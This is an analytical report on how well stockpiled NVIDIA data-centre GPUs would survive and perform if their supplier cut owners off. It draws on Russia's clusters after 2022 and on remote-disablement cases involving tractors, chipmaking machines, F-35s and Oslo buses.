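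Many companies, some of them Chinese, make storage drives, power supplies, fans and optical parts. The NVLink switch chips inside a server come only from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also dominates InfiniBand, a common type of network for connecting servers. Meta connects its largest clusters with a form of Ethernet instead, and an owner who did the same could buy replacement switches from several makers.

The makers of these parts could also withdraw support. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that left some storage drives unable to save new data. An owner who was cut off might never receive the fix, but could switch to another brand of drive.

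Cooling equipment caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later record, but bad cooling can shorten the life of every chip. In Titan, cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet. Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the GPUs in the bottom section survived for three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in the lowest positions of that section still worked, compared with just over 60% in the highest positions. Better cooling might be a cheaper way to make a stockpile last than a warehouse of spares.

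### What frozen software costs

NVIDIA normally supports a generation of chips for much longer than any one driver branch. It launched Volta, the data-centre generation before Ampere, in 2017 and dropped it from its CUDA programming toolkit in August 2025, with version 13.0. The last driver branch for Volta is a long-term one that began the same month, so fixes should continue until 2028. If NVIDIA treated Hopper the same way, new toolkits would support it until about 2030 and driver fixes would continue until about 2033.

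An owner who was cut off would officially lose this support at once. But NVIDIA would still publish Hopper drivers for its other customers, and the owner could use a copy obtained through a third country, because the chip checks NVIDIA's signature, not who downloaded the file. H20 owners are more vulnerable, because NVIDIA made that chip for China and could drop it from new drivers without affecting many customers elsewhere.

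Other software can drop support for a chip sooner. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building AI models, cannot support Volta in packages compiled with CUDA 13, though packages compiled with an older toolkit still work. FlashAttention, a widely used library that speeds up language models, has required Ampere or newer chips since its second version, released in 2023, six years after Volta. Its third version, released in 2024, was written for Hopper. An owner can keep using the older versions, but new models may come with code written for the latest ones.

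Chips that stop receiving software updates can also miss out on speed improvements. In March 2024 NVIDIA reported that six months of software improvements had nearly tripled the speed at which the H100 ran one trained language model in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Training improved less, with the same number of H100s becoming up to 27% faster in a year. NVIDIA chose which results to advertise, so other work may have gained less. An owner who stopped updating the software in late 2023 could still have lost more capacity by missing those improvements than from several years of chip failures.

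The gains from software updates are usually largest when a chip is new, because its software is still immature. Lablup describes early B200 software that failed on some ordinary tasks, partly because Triton, an open-source compiler for GPU code, did not yet support CUDA 13. Reliability also improves with time. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of Meta's AMD chips more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed new kinds of fault. A cutoff would therefore do the most damage soon after a chip's launch. Hopper has been in use for about four years, and its owners have already received most of the easy improvements.

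Even mature software has bugs that only the maker can easily fix. Kokolis and colleagues found that a driver bug was the main cause of job failures on one of Meta's clusters in late 2023. In another case, new code made the GPUs' management processor stop responding until a driver patch fixed the problem. An owner who froze the driver at the wrong moment would have been stuck with such a fault. *TrainMover* (2024) notes that training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches, and firmware and driver updates.

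The risk from missing security patches depends on who uses the cluster. In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which lets separately packaged programs use a GPU. The flaw could have let a malicious package take over the whole server. A cloud company that runs customers' programs could not safely leave such a flaw unpatched, but an isolated laboratory that runs only its own programs would face much less danger.

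### Doing the supplier's work

An owner with good engineers can replace some of NVIDIA's software work. The engineers could adapt the open part of NVIDIA's driver to newer versions of Linux, so the rest of the operating system could still receive security fixes. But they could only work around bugs in the closed firmware and CUDA libraries.

Triton can generate fast GPU code without NVIDIA's ready-made libraries, but it relies on an NVIDIA tool for the last step of turning that code into instructions for the chip. A saved copy of the tool would keep working on the chips it already supports. Writing an independent replacement for it would be a much larger project, because NVIDIA does not fully document its chips' instructions.

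Much of the speed gained on real clusters comes from the owner's own code. The developers of Solar Open, the model trained on the cluster that Lablup studied, gained 13.7% by correcting a mismatch between number formats and 14.5% by removing unnecessary calculations. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1,000-GPU job that used its chips more efficiently as engineers improved the code over ten days. Salpekar and colleagues let most of a cluster of nearly 100,000 GPUs keep working while a failed section recovered. They estimate that this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

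Few stockpilers have engineers as skilled as Meta's or ByteDance's. A large Chinese technology company could probably keep its clusters running well for years, while a university or a small state might struggle with the first serious driver bug.

### Chips that work but fall behind

Some estimates of a three-year GPU lifetime are based on profit rather than breakdowns. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis in which an H100 made $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. The chip still worked, but newer ones did far more computing with the same electricity. Goedecke traces another three-year claim, about physical lifetime, to an anonymous Google engineer in what seems to have been a paid interview. He counters it with Google's statement that it had eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and the Amazon cloud division's claim in February 2026 that it had never retired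 an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in making their equipment sound durable, but they also know far more about their own fleets than outsiders do.

A company that can buy newer chips may be wise to scrap an H100 after four years, especially if electricity is scarce. After a cutoff, an owner who could not replace the H100 would keep it as long as its work was worth more than the power and staff it needed. High black-market prices in China suggest that this could be a long time.

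The owner would still fall behind competitors. Goedecke roughly estimates that one B100, a Blackwell chip, does five times the work of an A100 using twice the electricity. If an owner keeps 1,000 A100s for five years and loses 14% of them to failures, while a rival replaces 1,000 A100s with 1,000 B100s, the owner ends up with 17% of the rival's computing power. Even with no failures, the figure would be only 20%.

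## Cases of equipment cut off or disabled by its supplier

NVIDIA stopped selling in Russia in 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, when Yandex, Sber and others had recently installed large clusters of its chips. There is no public report that anyone switched those chips off. Their owners lost access to new hardware, some software licences and NVIDIA's help, but most found ways around at least part of the loss. Better evidence on remote disablement comes from equipment that has its own connection to outside networks, such as tractors and buses.

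### How NVIDIA left Russia

NVIDIA suspended all sales to Russia in March 2022, as Intel and AMD had done, although US sanctions then covered only some of its products (Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia suspends all sales to Russia, joining AMD and Intel*). According to Kholodnova's *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia*, the company stopped selling and renewing licences for its Grid software in July, and the US government banned exports of advanced accelerators to Russia in September. In October NVIDIA said it was ceasing all activities in the country, where it had more than 240 staff (Silicon UK's *Nvidia Confirms Complete Russia Withdrawal*). Russia accounted for only about 2% of its sales.

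The end of Grid licences had the most visible effect on equipment already installed. Grid was an earlier name for NVIDIA's vGPU software, which Russian cloud gaming companies used to run games on their own servers and stream them to players. Andreikovets reports in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* that a server with two NVIDIA cards had handled eight players at once, but could handle only two without the licences. This is consistent with each player now needing a whole card. The hardware was undamaged, but it had lost three-quarters of its capacity for this work, and cloud gaming prices began to rise.

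Andreikovets was summarising the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, so the evidence is second-hand. The article also warned of trouble for supercomputers at Sber, Yandex and the telephone company MTS, which also used Grid. There is no public sign that those supercomputers had trouble, and training a model on whole GPUs does not require Grid.

NVIDIA seems to have restricted downloads much less consistently than sales. On 23 October 2024 its website began refusing drivers for GeForce gaming cards to users in Russia and Belarus. The downloads still worked through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, according to Volokita (2024), in *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia*. Access returned the next day. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributed the block to a presumed technical error, and NVIDIA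 did not comment. So more than two years after NVIDIA left Russia, Russians could ordinarily still download its gaming drivers from its website. NVIDIA may have treated data-centre drivers differently, but anyone could have copied those from a customer abroad.

In the forum thread *Cannot download and install Maya 2023.1 Omniverse Connector*, maxuzkikh, a user in Russia, could not install an add-on for Omniverse, NVIDIA's 3D design platform. Someone replied that the error can appear when a user connects from a restricted country, and that NVIDIA complies with sanctions. maxuzkikh planned to try a VPN or ask American colleagues for help.

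9to5Google reported that NVIDIA also decided to close GeForce Now, its cloud gaming service, in Russia. Customers who had rented computing from NVIDIA could not prevent this, but Russian companies that owned GPUs still had them.

### What became of the supercomputers

Four of the large pre-war Russian machines still appear in the June 2026 edition of TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest known supercomputers. The 2021 ranks come from RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second.

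| Machine | Owner | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 | Listed speed in 2026 (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 19 | 101 | 21.53 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 36 | 134 | 16.02 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 40 | 161 | 12.81 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 43 | 167 | 11.95 |

The 2026 listing does not prove that the machines survived, because the list has probably carried old results forward. According to Yandex's *Supercomputers*, Chervonenkis has 1,592 A100s and scored 21,530 teraflops, exactly the speed listed in 2026. At a 3% annual failure rate, about 200 of those GPUs would have failed by then unless Yandex replaced them, and a new test would be unlikely to match the old score to four digits. Christofari Neo's listed score also matches the one in ICT.Moscow's *Christofari Neo* (2021), published when the machine was new. Chervonenkis's listed speed did not change, but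 it fell 82 places because others built faster machines.

Rental offers are better evidence, because a company that advertises chips by the hour has to be able to supply them. Yandex Cloud's *Graphics accelerators (GPUs)* still listed A100s and the older V100s and T4s in 2026, though new customers had to request an allowance first. Sber's former cloud subsidiary, now called Cloud.ru, listed V100s, A100s and H100s in late 2025. One offer was a server with 16 V100s. That matches the DGX-2, the NVIDIA server Sber used to build the first Christofari in 2019, so these are probably the same machines.

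Cloud.ru charged about 1,460 roubles an hour for four A100s and 2,526 roubles for four H100s paired with the same processors and memory. Five years after NVIDIA launched the A100, it still rented for 58% of its successor's price, which gives owners good reason to keep old chips running.

The National Research University Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow also lists many older chips. Its cluster has 116 V100s and 48 A100s, alongside 20 H200s and four H100s. It is unclear when HSE bought the older ones, but V100s were already well out of date by 2022. An upgrade in December 2025 raised the cluster's peak speed from 2.2 to 3.5 petaflops, but HSE says its capacity is no longer sufficient because demand is growing faster than it can upgrade.

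The worst report is about Moscow State University's older supercomputer, Lomonosov-2, which "regularly breaks down", according to The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter*. But Lomonosov-2 dates from 2014, and a machine that old would probably be unreliable anywhere.

### Training after the cutoff

Sber kept releasing language models. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes models that Sber trained from scratch for Russian, and in March 2026 the company launched GigaChat Ultra, which has a reasoning mode. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, Sber relies on stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian-made hardware. The stockpile was therefore still useful four years after the cutoff. However, no public source connects a particular model to the chips Sber owned before 2022, so most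 of the training may have run on newer imports.

Those imports are the main reason Russia is not a clean test. Moscow State University's newer machine, the MSU-270, cost at least $37.4 million, and its builders bought the NVIDIA parts through a Chinese intermediary. The tender papers listed the parts under a nonexistent brand, SOLAR PEAK. Cloud.ru and HSE also have H100s, which NVIDIA first shipped after it had stopped selling to Russia. In February 2026 the Russian server maker YADRO announced that it had tested its servers with H200s and a Blackwell card (www1.ru, 2026). These owners, like the customers of China's repair workshops, could get around the supplier's refusal by paying someone else.

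Paying someone else evidently wasn't enough for Sber, whose chief executive, German Gref, said in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. Reuters (2026) noted that Sber would have to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and that the best Chinese chip still trailed the H200. VTB, another large Russian bank, had begun moving its AI work to Chinese GPUs in March. Its deputy president said they performed well without major software changes, but VTB had just bought the GPUs and is not a neutral judge of them.

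The Russian case is also some evidence against a kill switch, though I would not put much weight on it. In 2022 the US government had a strong motive to damage Russian computing, and Yandex and Sber had thousands of NVIDIA chips in known places. A sudden failure of all of them would have been hard to hide from the companies' customers.

A government that had a remote kill switch might save it for a war of its own, since using it once would reveal it to every other buyer. The chips were also Volta and Ampere models, so the fact that they kept working is weak evidence about the later Hopper generation.

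### Tractors locked after a theft

In spring 2022 Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol stole 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership. They took some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found that the machines would not work because someone had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister broke the story for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*.

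The machines had GPS and a remote link, which let their owner track them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. Many retellings credit John Deere with locking them, but the trade magazine Farm Equipment attributes the lock to the dealer, Agrotek. If Agrotek did so, it was an owner using a security feature it knew about on stolen goods, much as people lock a stolen phone. Reber, NVIDIA's security chief, called that kind of function acceptable. Buyers of AI chips fear something much closer to a maker locking a customer's tractor against the customer's wishes.

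The account comes from a single source, a Ukrainian businessman whom CNN did not name. Later reports, such as DW's, repeat CNN's. The machines were locked by the time the thieves tried to use them, but it is unclear when the lock took effect. Still, the story is plausible because tracking and remote control were ordinary features of the equipment.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips, and TSMC uses them in Taiwan to make NVIDIA's processors. In 2024 Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades* reported that both companies had ways to disable the machines. US officials had privately worried about what would happen to the equipment if China invaded Taiwan. When the Dutch government asked about the threat, ASML reassured officials that it could shut the machines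 down remotely.

Bloomberg's anonymous sources described a shutdown capability that nobody is known to have used. Other versions, including Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, carry the same text, so they don't independently confirm the report. The companies and their governments would benefit if Chinese leaders believed the story, whether or not the shutdown would work, because an invader gains less from factories it cannot run.

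TSMC would presumably want the shutdown, which is meant to keep anyone who seizes the machines from using them. The supplier and the owner are on the same side, as they were in Melitopol. A Chinese company that owns H20s, by contrast, fears the supplier and the supplier's government.

### The F-35 and its spare parts

After President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, European newspapers began to ask whether the United States could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied on 18 March that "there is no kill switch", in a statement in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. Both the office and Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, had an interest in denying the rumour. The Belgian chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, had less reason to protect the seller, and he said Belgium had no indication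 that a remote shutdown was possible, according to The War Zone's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

Vansina added that the F-35 depends on a worldwide supply of spare parts, which circulate between the countries that fly it. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, told Breaking Defense (2025) that there is no electronic kill switch, but that the United States could hobble the jets by withholding maintenance and parts and by cutting the aircraft off from its computer networks. The F-35 also needs regular software updates.

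The F-35 fleet's record shows how much spare parts matter. The share of time that the jets could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO had found problems including a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors. The jets spend this much time out of action even while the supplier is trying to help, so if it stopped helping an ally, that ally's jets would probably be grounded long before the ally needed to worry about a secret switch.

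A GPU is much less fragile than an F-35. It has few moving parts, and most GPUs in a stockpile would probably last more than five years without repairs. The F-35 case supports the point that a supplier can do serious harm just by stopping its help, but a GPU cluster should decline more slowly than a squadron.

### Chinese buses in Oslo

Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, compared two electric buses in 2025: a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from VDL, a Dutch company. The Yutong bus could receive software updates over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The same connection gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

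Yutong had access to the buses for legitimate maintenance, as ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* explained. Ruter found no kill switch, meaning a function whose only purpose is to stop the bus. Some coverage missed this distinction. Fortune (2025) opened with a test that "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", which sounds as though someone had tried to turn off a bus remotely.

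This case is the best sourced of these because the owner examined the equipment itself and published its findings. The Dutch VDL bus had no remote updates, so changing its software required a physical connection. Both makers controlled the software on their buses, but only the Chinese maker could reach its bus from another country. Ruter, the Norwegian transport authority, responded with stricter security requirements for future purchases. It had much the same problem as the Chinese regulator that questioned NVIDIA about the H20, but it could test its suspicion more easily because a mobile connection is far easier to find than a few lines of encrypted firmware.

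### Where a data-centre GPU falls

The table compares the cases on four points that affect how easily someone could stop a device from abroad.

| Device | Routinely connected? | Dependent on the maker's service? | Stopping function built in beforehand? | Did the owner have warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian clusters using whole GPUs | Only through their servers | Not for running existing work | None known | Very little before sales stopped |
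| Russian gaming servers using Grid | Only through their servers | Yes, for licences | Yes, a disclosed licence check | About four months after sales stopped |
| Stolen farm machines | Yes | Unclear | Yes | The dealer knew; the thieves apparently did not |
| ASML's machines | Reportedly reachable | Yes, heavily | Reportedly | TSMC reportedly has plans of its own |
| F-35 | Yes, for updates and logistics | Yes, heavily | The Pentagon denies it | Public debate, but no cutoff so far |
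| Yutong bus | Yes, by mobile network | For updates and diagnostics | Maintenance access that could serve | Only once Ruter had tested it |

A GPU is more like the Dutch bus than the Chinese one in that it has no outside connection of its own. But an owner who lets a cluster install updates automatically gives up much of this advantage.

How much a chip's owner depends on its maker varies with how the owner uses the chip. A laboratory that trains models on whole GPUs needs NVIDIA about as little as Yandex did after 2022, at least until something breaks or a new program requires a new driver. A company that shares its GPUs through vGPU depends on NVIDIA as the Russian gaming companies did.

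In the cases where someone could stop a device remotely, the means existed before the dispute began. Agrotek's lock was in place before the theft, and Yutong already had its maintenance connection when Ruter looked for one. NVIDIA denies that its GPUs have any such function, and nobody has published evidence of one. But as the Yutong bus illustrates, a maker that controls a device's updates does not need a purpose-built switch to stop it. NVIDIA also controls the updates to its chips, but it has to get the owner to install them.

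Today's buyers have had much more warning than the Russians did. Yandex and Sber built their machines for ordinary business and had little time to prepare before NVIDIA stopped selling. Chinese companies have seen export rules change for four years, so they know a cutoff is possible. They can save drivers, buy spares, avoid vGPU and test their clusters offline while NVIDIA still answers their questions. This warning would not help them against a hidden switch, because following export policy does not show an owner what is inside the chip.

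Six cases are too few to estimate a probability, and they are not a random sample. Journalists covered the tractors because the theft of $5 million of machinery that the thieves couldn't use was newsworthy. A supplier quietly declining to send a replacement part is less so, and the published cases therefore probably overrepresent remote locks and underrepresent ordinary refusals. In none of the six did a supplier remotely disable equipment that a customer had paid for and still held, but a successful secret attack might look like a bad power supply, and the victim might never report it.

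The Russian record is also incomplete, because the machines' owners have reasons not to publish the failure counts that would show how well the machines aged. If a third of Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer has failed, announcing it would show Western governments that their sanctions were working. An owner that kept its cluster whole with smuggled parts has just as good a reason to keep quiet.
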